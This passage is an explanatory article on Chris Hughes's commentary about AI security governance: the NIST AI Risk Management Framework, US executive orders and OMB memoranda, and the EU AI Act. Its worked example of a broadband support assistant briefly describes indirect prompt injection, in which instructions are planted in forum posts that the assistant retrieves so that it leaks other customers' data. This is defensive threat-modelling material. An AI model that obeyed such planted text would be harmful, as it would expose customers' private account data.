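# Chris Hughes on AI security governance: the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, US federal policy and the EU AI Act

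## Who Chris Hughes is and what kinds of rules he explains

Chris Hughes is an American cybersecurity practitioner who explains AI rules to the people who run security programmes in companies and government agencies. He usually writes for the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security. Since 2023 he has written about the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He has also covered the orders and memoranda in which the White House tells federal agencies how to handle AI, and the European Union's AI Act, a law with fines for violations. Practitioners group these topics under AI security governance, the policies and checks by which an organisation decides which AI systems to use, who is responsible for them, and what happens when one goes wrong.

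### Career and present posts

Hughes served on active duty in the US Air Force and later held civilian posts with the Navy and with FedRAMP, the General Services Administration programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Aquia's profile *Chris Hughes* also lists several years of private consulting and some teaching in cybersecurity master's programmes. He co-founded Aquia, a cloud and security consultancy, and was its CISO before becoming its chief executive. In May 2023 Aquia (2023) announced that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had chosen him as one of its first Cyber Innovation Fellows. The fellowship places private-sector specialists with government technical teams several days a week.

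He co-wrote *Software Transparency*, a book on the software supply chain (the outside components and suppliers a program depends on). *Effective Vulnerability Management* and *Securing Agentic AI* followed. The last is about AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or sending email instead of only producing text.

The FedRAMP job is the most relevant item on this list. FedRAMP requires companies that sell cloud services to the government to meet security controls from a NIST catalogue. Hughes has therefore worked with NIST guidance that became mandatory for vendors, which is a recurring theme in AI governance too.

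It is only partly clear which posts Hughes holds in December 2026, because the public profiles disagree. His role at his newsletter is the best supported. Resilient Cyber (2026) was still appearing weekly in September, and the Cloud Security Alliance's profile *Chris Hughes*, online at the end of November, lists him only as its founder. Zenity's profile *Chris Hughes* says he is "now serving" as vice president of security strategy at that company, which sells security software for AI agents. Hughes's trade-magazine article *Securing what you cannot see* gives nearly the same title. Zenity's page has no date but must come from 2026, since it lists an essay he wrote that year. The Cloud Security Alliance's profile does not mention Zenity.

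Hughes called himself chief executive of Aquia in issue 74 of Resilient Cyber, in November 2025. His Zenity and Cloud Security Alliance profiles both list chief executive among the jobs he has had, so he has probably left Aquia, though neither gives a date. The safest description of him is founder of Resilient Cyber and, for at least part of 2026, an executive at Zenity.

### Commercial interests

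Hughes has earned money from several businesses that benefit when organisations spend more on security. One is Aquia, which he has described as focused on the public sector and defence, where new federal rules tend to create consulting work. Another is Endor Labs, which sells tools for finding flaws in open-source software. In *Chris Hughes Joins Endor Labs as Chief Security Advisor*, Hughes (2023) wrote that the role covered content, product feedback and strategy, and "industry outreach and evangelism". He still held it in November 2025. According to SC Media's profile *Chris Hughes*, he also advises various cybersecurity startups.

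Zenity matters most for his recent writing on governance. The company sells security and governance for AI agents to large enterprises, and has tripled its revenue in each of the past two years, according to Intel Capital's *Zenity Raises $125 Million*. In early 2026 Hughes published an essay with Zenity, then reprinted it on Resilient Cyber as *The Agentic AI Governance Blind Spot*. He argued that the AI RMF, the EU AI Act and ISO 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) never mention agents, and that organisations must build their own controls for them. Zenity's version ends with a link to the company's own framework and an offer of a demonstration.

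The conclusion clearly suits the product, but that doesn't make it wrong, and anyone can repeat the keyword search behind the central claim. Hughes's further judgement that the omission is "a structural failure in the governance landscape" is harder to check, so who employs him matters more there. He tells his newsletter readers in the first line that the essay first ran at Zenity.

The newsletter also sells advertising. Under Resilient Cyber's sponsorship terms, sponsors get a clearly marked section and no influence over the rest of the issue, and the newsletter does not officially endorse products. It sells roughly thirty-minute podcast interviews in which company representatives discuss the need for their products. Past sponsors include Google, GitHub and the cloud-security company Wiz.

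Issue 74 opened with an advertisement for Drata, whose software automates compliance. Further down, Hughes praised a new Endor Labs product and disclosed in the same passage that he advises the company. He also wrote that many security professionals want the US to regulate more like the EU because compliance drives security spending, a self-interest he described as "often dressed as altruism and safety". Hughes himself thought the EU was too intent on regulating and too little concerned with the economic cost, a position that conflicts with at least one of his own interests.

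### Short briefings and newsletter essays

Hughes's pieces on governance come in two main formats. The earlier ones are briefings for Cloud Wars, a business-technology site. In *Decoding the EU AI Act*, Hughes (2023) covers the whole law in a five-minute read, with a paragraph or so on each of four risk levels, a note on fines, and a practical list of what a CISO should find out. The list includes how the company's products use AI, what data they involve, and which risk level each product falls under. He cites no article of the Act, and a reader would have to go to the text to find out whether a particular product counts as high-risk.

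*NIST Provides Comprehensive Resources for AI Risk Management, GenAI Use Cases* (Hughes, 2024) is a four-minute read on the AI RMF and its companion for generative AI, built the same way. Hughes also presented the Cybersecurity Minute, a video series for the site. In one episode, *Beyond Bolting On* (Hughes, 2023), he went through guidelines on secure AI development from CISA and its British counterpart, stage by stage from design to maintenance.

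The newsletter is longer and more personal. Each weekly issue takes seven to twenty minutes to read, and in it Hughes comments on many subjects, including company takeovers, new vulnerabilities and AI policy. Between issues he publishes essays, which he calls deep dives, most of them about a single report or framework. The newsletter had over 45,000 subscribers in May 2025 and over 40,000 that November, according to its pitches to sponsors.

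In his briefings, Hughes tells busy executives that a document exists, roughly what is in it and why they should assign someone to it. This is not legal analysis or research, since he does not interpret disputed provisions or collect his own data, apart from the keyword search in the 2026 essay. The briefings are useful, but summaries this short leave out most of the conditions and exceptions, which often decide the outcome under legal rules.

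### Four kinds of instrument

Hughes writes about four kinds of documents, which differ in whom they bind, who enforces them and how easy they are to undo.

The AI RMF is voluntary, and NIST, a standards body within the US Commerce Department, has no power to fine a company for ignoring it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says the framework's suggested actions "do not constitute a checklist", so an inspector would have no fixed list to check a company against. NIST can rewrite the framework without a vote of Congress and is now preparing a revised version. A voluntary framework becomes binding only when others adopt it, for example when a customer writes it into a contract or an agency makes it a condition of purchase, as FedRAMP does with NIST's security controls.

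An executive order is a US president's directive to federal agencies. It binds the officials who work for the president, and the president enforces it mainly by supervising them and, if necessary, replacing them. Courts can block an order that exceeds the president's legal powers. An order directly binds private companies only where an existing statute gives the president authority over them. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Joe Biden used one such statute, the Defense Production Act, to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the government.

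Executive orders are also easy to undo. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, less than fifteen months after it was issued. A single order can also contain both requirements and voluntary requests. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) describes a June 2026 order in which Trump told agencies to strengthen their cyber defences within 30 days but let AI companies choose whether to submit advanced models for government review.

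Memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) rank one level below executive orders. OMB is the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, and it uses memoranda to tell them how to carry out policy. It can press a slow agency through reporting deadlines, reviews and the budget process. In a March 2024 memorandum, it told agencies to appoint chief AI officers. Security Magazine's *Security leaders weigh in on the White House's order regarding AI* (2024) called this "a new order", an example of how readily the trade press confuses memoranda with executive orders.

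OMB can replace a memorandum at any time, and it replaced that one in April 2025. But Congress had already required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, in the AI in Government Act of 2020, so OMB still needed some memorandum after Biden's order ended, even though the contents changed.

Orders and memoranda do not bind ordinary private companies, but they affect companies that sell to the government through the terms of their contracts. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* advised contractors to watch for CISA's binding operational directives, which are compulsory instructions to civilian agencies, because these "routinely cascade" into requirements for vendors. The contracting agency then enforces those requirements through a buyer's ordinary remedies.

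A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and it can bind everyone it covers. Chaudhary (2025) notes in *How Can ISO/IEC 42001 & NIST AI RMF Help Comply* that the EU AI Act is formally a regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. A regulation is the closest EU equivalent to a statute because it applies directly in every member state. The Act also covers companies based elsewhere that sell AI systems in the EU. Member state authorities do most of the enforcement. Hughes correctly gave the highest fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue.

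To undo a law of this kind, the European Commission must propose the change, and both the European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit, must agree to it. The process is slow, but it can take less than a year. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's duties for high-risk systems (AI in uses such as hiring or critical infrastructure), and the resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus, was in force by 27 July 2026.

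A small firm that sells a tool for summarising documents, for example, can choose whether to use the AI RMF. If a federal agency wants to buy the tool, the contract may include clauses based on the agency's obligations under orders and memoranda, and the firm can decline the business. If the firm sells the tool in the EU, the Act applies even if the firm has no office there, and the firm can avoid it only by leaving that market.

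Hughes made the same distinction in December 2023, when he contrasted a voluntary US approach with an EU law that bans some uses and penalizes violations. The contrast was right for most private companies, but it fits federal agencies poorly because Executive Order 14110 imposed mandatory tasks on them. It also leaves out the reporting requirement for the largest developers.

### The instruments and Hughes's pieces by date

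Hughes's newsletter archives for 2025 and 2026 make it possible to set his main pieces on these subjects beside the instruments themselves.

| Year | Instruments | Hughes's main pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI RMF (26 January); Executive Order 14110 (30 October) | *Decoding the EU AI Act* (22 December) |
| 2024 | OMB memorandum M-24-10 (28 March); Generative AI Profile (26 July); EU AI Act in force (1 August) | *NIST Provides Comprehensive Resources* (21 August) |
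| 2025 | Revocation of Executive Order 14110 (20 January); Executive Order 14179 (23 January); OMB memorandum M-25-21 (3 April) | Newsletter issues 49 (29 May), 55 (10 July) and 57 (24 July); *AI Adoption: Seatbelts, Air Bags & Oversight Optional* (5 August); issue 74 (November) |
| 2026 | Executive order on advanced AI innovation and security (2 June); national security memorandum on AI (5 June); Digital Omnibus in force (27 July) | *The Agentic AI Governance Blind Spot* (early in the year); newsletter issues 96 (7 May), 98 (22 May), 100 (4 June) and 101 (11 June) |

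Two of Hughes's statements get the timing wrong. In August 2024 he presented the AI RMF as one of the resources NIST published in response to the October 2023 executive order, but NIST had released the framework nine months before Biden signed the order. NIST did write the framework's companion document, the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, partly to fulfil the order, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page (2025). In December 2023 Hughes wrote that the EU had recently passed the AI Act, but negotiators had reached only a provisional agreement. Parliament voted on the text the following March, and the law took effect in August 2024.

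Outdated material is a bigger problem than either slip. The newsletter is current, and issue 100 covered the executive order of 2 June 2026 two days after Trump signed it. The Cloud Wars briefings, however, are not updated after publication. In November 2026 the August 2024 piece was still online, with Executive Order 14110 as its starting point and no note that the order had been revoked almost two years earlier.

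## Using the NIST framework to govern an organisation's AI

Hughes's main account of the AI RMF is his August 2024 briefing for Cloud Wars. In it, he recommends two NIST documents: the AI RMF, which covers all kinds of AI, and the Generative AI Profile, which lists further risks and suggested actions for systems that produce text, images or other content. His description is mostly accurate, but it leaves out much of the security material, which a CISO would probably look for first.

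Hughes's mistake in tracing the AI RMF to Executive Order 14110 could still lead readers who know that Trump revoked the order to conclude that the framework lapsed with it. Congress had called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Of the two, only the Profile, published as NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), was written in response to the order.

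### Hughes's summary beside NIST's text

The AI RMF has four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and culture that an organisation needs before it can handle AI risk. In Map, staff work out what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it could harm. In Measure, they test and track those risks, and in Manage, they decide what to do about them.

Hughes names all four functions but puts Govern last, and describes the framework as "oriented around" the other three, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST puts Govern first and expects most users to set it up before they start on Map. Each function is divided into categories and subcategories, and the subcategories describe results. For example, GOVERN 1.6 describes an organisation where "mechanisms are in place to inventory AI systems". NIST's suggestions for achieving these results are in a separate online Playbook, so a security team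 looking for instructions will find few in the AI RMF itself.

NIST also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The system should be valid and reliable, meaning it does its intended job consistently. It should also be safe, and "secure and resilient" against attacks and failures. Information about it should be available and someone should be accountable for it. Its workings and results should be explainable, and it should protect privacy and limit harmful bias. Hughes's text mentions validity, reliability, safety, fairness and privacy but omits "secure and resilient", which is odd for a security writer. NIST's passage on security is short, though. It mentions a few common concerns, such as poisoned training data and stolen models, and refers readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its older Risk Management Framework.

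Hughes correctly explains that profiles fit the framework to particular uses. He describes the tables in the Generative AI Profile, where each row has an identifier, a suggested action and the risks it addresses. He adds that the tables list the relevant "AI actors", meaning the people involved. NIST lists these actors for each subcategory, not for each action, and names only broad kinds of work such as "Governance and Oversight", so a CISO still has to decide which employee does what.

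The Profile covers twelve risks. Hughes names five of them (dangerous recommendations, data privacy, the ways people and AI systems interact, information integrity, and intellectual property) and says there are more. One he leaves out is information security. NIST divides this risk in two, since generative AI makes it easier to attack other systems and is itself a new target. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker writes text that makes a model behave in ways its owner did not intend. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides that text in material the system will later retrieve.

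### A customer-service assistant

Suppose a broadband company plans to put an assistant on its website, using a language model from an outside supplier. The assistant will answer billing questions, search the company's help pages and customer forum, and look up the accounts of logged-in customers. The company and its figures are invented, but the actions with identifiers come from NIST's tables. The identifiers all begin with GV, for Govern, because NIST puts many policies under that function even though staff carry them out under the others.

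**Govern.** The company makes one executive answerable for the assistant and adds it to the inventory of AI systems (GV-1.6-001). It extends its supplier checks to cover AI security and privacy (GV-6.1-009) and writes security requirements into the contract (GV-6.1-004).

The first of Hughes's two sample actions also belongs here. He suggests keeping documents long-term for auditing, investigation and tracing where content came from, and ties this to information integrity. The closest entry in the Govern tables, GV-1.5-003, is narrower and covers the history of tests and of the methods for making content traceable. Under either wording, the company would keep the test results for each version of the assistant. Hughes's wording would also justify keeping transcripts, which would help if a customer disputed what the assistant said about a cancellation fee, but the company would then have to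 protect the personal data in them.

**Map.** Staff write down what the assistant is for, who will use it and what it must refuse to do. They then do threat modelling (GV-3.2-005), working out how someone might attack the system. For example, a customer could try to get the assistant to reveal another person's account, or an outsider could plant instructions in a forum post that the assistant later retrieves.

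Hughes's second sample action, under Map, is to audit the system's output periodically for privacy risks and exposed personal data. The company might check 200 conversations a month for details that the customer had no right to see. NIST expects an organisation to know enough by the end of this stage to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

**Measure.** The company tests the assistant's safeguards before launch and at intervals afterwards (GV-1.2-002), against minimum thresholds for approval (GV-1.3-002). NIST gives no figures, so the company sets its own: none of 1,000 attempts to extract another customer's data may succeed, and 97% of billing answers must be correct. To know whether 97% is good, it must also check how often its staff get the same questions right. NIST recommends such a baseline for systems that replace human work, and warns that laboratory results may differ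 from those in real use.

**Manage.** In the first test, four of the 1,000 attempts succeed, all through planted forum posts. The company stops the assistant from searching the forum, makes the account system refuse requests for any account other than the logged-in customer's, and repeats the test. After a clean result, the company launches the assistant with a record of the remaining risks and a way to switch it off (GV-1.7-001). Staff report incidents on a standard form with the date, a description and the people affected (GV-4.3-002), then review how well they responded (GV-1.5-002).

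NIST tags all of these actions except GV-1.5-003 and GV-1.3-002 with information security. A CISO short of time could start with the rows that have that tag.

### What the OWASP checklist and the AI Controls Matrix add

In this example the company had to work out for itself how to examine its supplier and which technical safeguards to install. Hughes ends his NIST briefing by recommending material from OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance, and he has written about a document from each that is more specific on these points.

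OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security. Two months before the NIST briefing, Hughes (2024), in *CISO Perspective*, went through OWASP's governance checklist for large language models. The checklist covers many of the same topics as NIST's framework but more often specifies what to produce. For example, NIST calls for clear roles, while OWASP recommends a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. Besides an inventory of AI systems, OWASP recommends recording data sources and their sensitivity, and including AI components in the software bill of materials, a list of the parts that make up a program.

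For suppliers, the checklist calls for outside audits, penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) and code reviews, at the start and on a continuing basis. It also recommends red teaming, in which testers imitate attackers. Hughes warns that testing a system without permission may break the supplier's rules or the law, so the broadband company should get its supplier's agreement before it sends 1,000 hostile prompts.

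The checklist favours retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Hughes presents this as a way to get more value from a model, both in the Cloud Wars article and in the longer newsletter version, Resilient Cyber's *OWASP LLM AI Cybersecurity & Governance Checklist*. Neither version mentions that retrieval also exposes the model to indirect prompt injection, which is how the forum posts got through in the example.

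The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, went further with its AI Controls Matrix, a spreadsheet of specific safeguards. In July 2025, Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* counted 243 controls in 18 domains, ranging from encryption to human resources. The matrix shows whether a control typically belongs to the model provider, the customer or both. The broadband company could use it to agree with its supplier on who does what, which the AI RMF and the Profile leave to the contract.

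The matrix includes self-assessment questions and a sheet showing where its controls match or fall short of those in other frameworks, including the Generative AI Profile. Organisations can also have a third party validate their compliance, which is the closest thing to a pass mark in any of these documents. The current version, 1.1, has 247 control objectives and more material for auditors, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026).

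Hughes contributes to the Alliance, according to his Cloud Wars biography, but did not mention this when he congratulated its teams on "great work". His claims about the matrix are nevertheless more modest than the Alliance's own. He called it robust and coherent, and pointed out that no regulation requires it. The Alliance's chief technology officer, Catteddu (2025), called it "a paradigm shift in AI governance" in *Strategic Implementation of the CSA AI Controls Matrix*.

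### Are NIST's documents "powerful" and "comprehensive"?

Hughes concluded in 2024 that the AI RMF and the Profile were "powerful, comprehensive resources". Both are broad, but the Profile suggests actions for only some of the framework's subcategories, and its working group concentrated on governance, the origin of content, pre-release testing and incident disclosure. NIST also left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems because it wanted to cover only risks with some evidence behind them in 2024. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so this omission matters more now than when Hughes was writing.

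"Powerful" is harder to defend, because NIST does not check organisations that say they use the framework. NIST made it voluntary and general so that organisations of any size or sector could adapt it, and expected them to keep following the laws and sector rules that already applied. NIST also said that an organisation needs accountability, suitable incentives and commitment from senior managers, and conceded that "use of the AI RMF alone will not lead to these changes".

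NIST set no pass mark because it considers acceptable risk "highly contextual", and because experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risk. An error rate that is only a nuisance in a system that answers questions about broadband bills could kill someone in a system that advises on drug doses, so a single threshold would make little sense. NIST has kept to this approach. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported that in August 2026 NIST was seeking comments on a draft four-stage method for organisations to design their own AI evaluations.

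The reasoning is sound, but it means a customer learns almost nothing from a supplier's claim alone that it follows the AI RMF. Two suppliers could both truthfully make that claim even if one tolerates ten times as many data leaks as the other. The customer would learn more by asking each supplier for its thresholds and test results.

There is little evidence that the framework reduces harm. When NIST published it, the agency left evaluating its effectiveness to future work and encouraged users to check whether it had helped. NIST mostly expected better processes, such as clearer documentation and explicit decisions on whether to launch a system. These may well prevent some incidents, and in the example the launch threshold did catch a data leak. But Hughes offered no evidence of fewer or less serious incidents, so his description of the framework as "powerful" rests on confidence in NIST.

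### AI agents and the Cyber AI Profile

Hughes became more critical of the AI RMF once he turned to AI agents. In May 2025 he wrote an essay about MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework made for agents. That July he still approved of the AI RMF, and was glad that the Cloud Security Alliance had drawn on it instead of starting again. He openly criticised the AI RMF in the early 2026 essay with Zenity, complaining that it never mentions agents.

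Hughes has a point, though the framework does cover agents. NIST defines an AI system as one whose outputs can influence "real or virtual environments", with "varying levels of autonomy", which easily includes them. But it lacks specific advice. If the broadband company let its assistant issue refunds, a planted instruction could cost the company money, where before it could only produce a bad answer or leak data. The inventory, the threat modelling and the thresholds would still apply, but none of the actions in the example sets a refund limit or determines when a person must approve a payment. A company can fill that gap within the framework, so Hughes's phrase "structural failure" seems too strong.

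NIST has also started to fill this gap. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December. Hughes had recommended an earlier draft in his newsletter piece on OWASP. The catalogue gives security teams a common vocabulary for attacks and describes ways to reduce them, but NIST means it to inform later standards and practice guides, which will have to supply the detailed instructions. NIST is also revising the AI RMF, although the 2025 White House instruction quoted on NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page concerns other subjects.

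Of NIST's new documents, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to a CISO's daily work. The preliminary draft, published in December 2025, is organised around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which many security teams already use. It covers three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The broadband company's assistant belongs in the first area, and AI-written phishing emails belong in the third. NIST is also preparing "control overlays", which select the most important controls for AI systems from its security catalogue and adapt them.

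NIST is still developing the Cyber AI Profile. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. The project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments", and NIST plans to publish an initial public draft.

The page's new name follows a September 2026 executive order in which Trump told agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST has applied the change unevenly. The December draft keeps its old title, and NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework". It therefore helps to search for these documents under both names.

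The finished profile will be voluntary, like the AI RMF. But in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring says it could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. A company whose AI assistant leaked customer data might then have to explain in court why it had ignored the profile.

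## Following US federal AI policy as it changes

Hughes has written much more about recent federal AI policy than about the documents it replaced. He wrote a long essay on the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and later commented on the June 2026 executive order. He does not appear to have published a piece on Executive Order 14110 itself or on the OMB memorandum on how agencies should carry it out, so his opinion of either is unknown.

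### Executive Order 14110 and memorandum M-24-10

Biden's order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set other conditions. Developers had to report how they protected training from sophisticated attackers, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy), and the results of red-team tests. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models.

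The provisions on critical infrastructure could have affected many more CISOs. Regulators had 90 days to assess the risks of AI in sectors such as energy, and had to repeat the assessment every year. The Department of Homeland Security had to work the AI RMF into its safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, and White House officials were then to coordinate steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines mandatory. This could have made a voluntary framework a legal duty for a power company. Trump removed the instruction behind that plan when he revoked the order in January 2025.

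In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), OMB's director turned the order's goals for government AI into requirements with deadlines (Young, 2024). Each agency had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. Most agencies also had to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year and mark the ones that affected safety or rights. Safety-impacting AI included systems that control dams or electrical grids, and rights-impacting AI included systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a government benefit.

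Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply minimum practices to systems in both categories, or stop using any that didn't comply. A chief AI officer could waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

M-24-10 left existing cybersecurity rules in place. Young excluded the security and confidentiality of a model's training data and inputs from the memorandum's definition of AI risk, because more general federal policies still applied to them. An AI system still needed an authorisation to operate, a senior official's formal decision to accept its security risks. Young told agencies to use that process where possible to enforce the new AI practices, so an agency CISO mostly had to add AI questions to an existing review. Large agencies also had to include cybersecurity officials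 on their AI governance boards.

### The change to M-25-21

Trump revoked Biden's order on inauguration day and signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, three days later. OMB did not rescind M-24-10 until 3 April 2025, so agencies still had to comply with it for about ten weeks after the inauguration.

The replacement, M-25-21, has a very different tone. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, Vought (2025) told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and buy American AI where possible. But he kept the chief AI officers, the inventories, the governance boards and the public compliance plans. He merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies had a year, until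 April 2026, to document the minimum practices for these systems.

### A benefits-screening tool under both memoranda

Suppose a federal agency wants to buy a tool that reads applications for a housing benefit and recommends approval or denial. Caseworkers make the final decision, but they usually follow the recommendation.

Under both memoranda, such a tool is presumed to be covered, and a caseworker's sign-off does not exempt it. The agency's main steps would be as follows.

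| Step | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Public inventory | Yes, at least once a year | Yes, at least once a year |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, benefits, risks and data | Similar, plus costs and the signature of the official who accepts the risk |
| Testing before use | In realistic conditions | Against expected real-world outcomes |
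| Review by someone outside the development team | Yes | Yes |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required | Not listed as a separate step |
| Public input | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Telling applicants about an adverse AI-based decision | Required, with legal exceptions | Not listed |
| Human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
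| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Yes, where practicable | Not listed, except for some pilots |
| Pilots | Allowed as a final stage of testing, with safeguards | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |

The agency's security work barely changes. It still has to authorise the system, train the caseworkers and monitor the tool after launch. If the supplier will not hand over its code or model, the agency can test the tool by sending it sample applications and checking the answers. Both memoranda recommend contract terms that stop the supplier from using agency data to improve its commercial products without permission. Vought is slightly firmer than Young in requiring agencies to look for harm to the tool's security during monitoring, where feasible. In 2024, Young said only that agencies "should" defend systems against AI-specific attacks.

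Applicants lose more. Under M-24-10, the agency had to check whether the tool made more mistakes for some groups, such as older applicants, and fix disparities that led to unlawful discrimination. M-25-21 still requires the agency to monitor for possible violations of civil rights law and describe how it plans to prevent discrimination, but does not specify a method. Applicants can still appeal, but those who do not know that software recommended the denial have little reason to ask whether the software was wrong. Other laws may require the agency to explain a denial, so the effect will vary by benefit.

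A small change in wording could also exempt some tools from the rules. The 2024 presumption covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" a decision about benefits, while the 2025 presumption covers AI that serves as a "principal basis" for one. If the agency used the tool only to decide which applications to read first, it could more easily argue under the 2025 wording that the rules did not apply. In 2024, a chief AI officer had to determine personally that the rules did not apply, after a documented risk assessment. Now another official can make that determination and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

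A supplier can prepare for either version with the same file, one that records where its data came from, how it tested the tool, what the tool does badly and how accurate the tool is for different groups. The last item is no longer a separate federal requirement, but an agency worried about discrimination claims will probably still ask for it.

### Hughes on the AI Action Plan

The Action Plan sets out the administration's policies for speeding up AI development, building data centres, expanding the power supply, and exporting American AI. In his essay for Resilient Cyber, Hughes mostly explains the plan, but he gives his opinion on several of the security proposals.

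Hughes starts with deregulation. Under the AI Action Plan, agencies are to find and repeal rules that slow AI down, and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding on federal funding. The White House science office would first ask the public which federal rules get in the way, a step that Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* includes but Hughes leaves out. He contrasts the plan's deregulation with the EU's approach, but does not name any US rule that he would repeal.

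He also reports, without comment, that the plan calls for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), misinformation and climate change from the AI RMF. NIST is still revising the framework and does not appear to have published a new version. The change would be noticeable because the Govern function includes a category on workforce diversity and a Measure subcategory covers environmental impact. The material on information integrity is mainly in the Generative AI Profile. None of these passages deals with securing AI systems, so a CISO who uses the framework for that purpose would lose little.

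Hughes agrees with the plan that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make organisations less dependent on one supplier and let them keep sensitive data in-house. But he warns that the ecosystem is large and complex, with risks like those of open-source software. He also doubts that sensitive data always has to stay in-house. People once said it couldn't go in the cloud, but the Defense Department and intelligence agencies now run sensitive work there with encryption and other controls.

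He finds it interesting that the plan praised open models shortly after the Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which mainly sell closed ones. According to the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan*, the plan leaves developers free to decide how open to be and makes the government responsible for supporting open models. The praise therefore conflicts less with the contracts than it seems to.

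Hughes was "pleased" with the plan's section on critical infrastructure. He thinks AI could help operators that lack money and security staff, but warns that attackers use it too. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan proposes a centre, run by the Department of Homeland Security, where infrastructure operators would share information about threats to AI. Hughes says the plan would also use existing channels to share known AI vulnerabilities.

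His most practical advice on incident response is that private organisations run their own exercises, using a scenario CISA has published. Officials and companies had used it to rehearse an AI security incident. The broadband company from the NIST example could rehearse what to do if its assistant started revealing customer accounts. The plan also calls for CISA to add AI to its response playbooks, and encourages CISOs to work more closely with chief AI officers.

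Hughes writes that it "remains to be seen" how much of the plan the government will carry out after recent job and budget cuts, though he notes that some people expect AI to make up for part of the loss. He gives no staffing figures, but his concern is reasonable for the parts that depend on CISA, since it takes staff to write new playbooks.

Hughes is more careful about who benefits from the plan's push for large companies to use AI. He writes that one explanation for the push is that the government considers AI vital to the economy and national security. He could also see "some making the point" that the push would increase spending on companies close to the administration or backed by investors close to it. He doesn't say whether he agrees, and he names no company in that passage.

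### Why Secure by Design loses to speed and revenue

Hughes is most pessimistic about Secure by Design, the principle that makers should build security into their products. He supports it and has written about it often, but in the Resilient Cyber essay he says that speed to market and revenue "will always take the drivers seat" over a company's security goals, and he expects the same with AI.

His reasoning is that a company that delays a product to fix security problems loses sales at once, while much of the cost of an insecure product falls on customers, often years later. Hughes offers no data for this, and "always" is too strong, because companies do spend on security when customers insist on it. Cloud companies, for example, put up with FedRAMP's slow and expensive review because they cannot sell to much of the federal government without it.

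If Hughes is right about the incentives, voluntary policy will work mainly where security is cheap or already helps to sell the product. Where security delays a launch, a government would have to change the incentives through purchasing rules, legal liability or regulation. The Action Plan does little of this. Hughes lists two actions under Secure by Design: refining the Defense Department's AI frameworks and publishing an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. These could influence suppliers to those agencies, but they place no duty on companies that sell to other customers, such as hospitals.

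CyberScoop quotes a broader line from the plan, that all AI in "safety-critical or homeland security applications" should be secure by design. But "should" creates no penalty for noncompliance, and critics had dismissed technology companies' earlier voluntary commitments as a "pinky promise".

Hughes does not draw this conclusion himself. He ends the essay by urging readers to follow guidance from NIST, OWASP and others. That is sensible advice for a CISO, but it again relies on companies acting voluntarily, and by his own argument they have little reason to. A CISO can at least apply the argument when buying products, by putting security requirements into contracts before signing.

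### The June 2026 order and its disputed voluntary status

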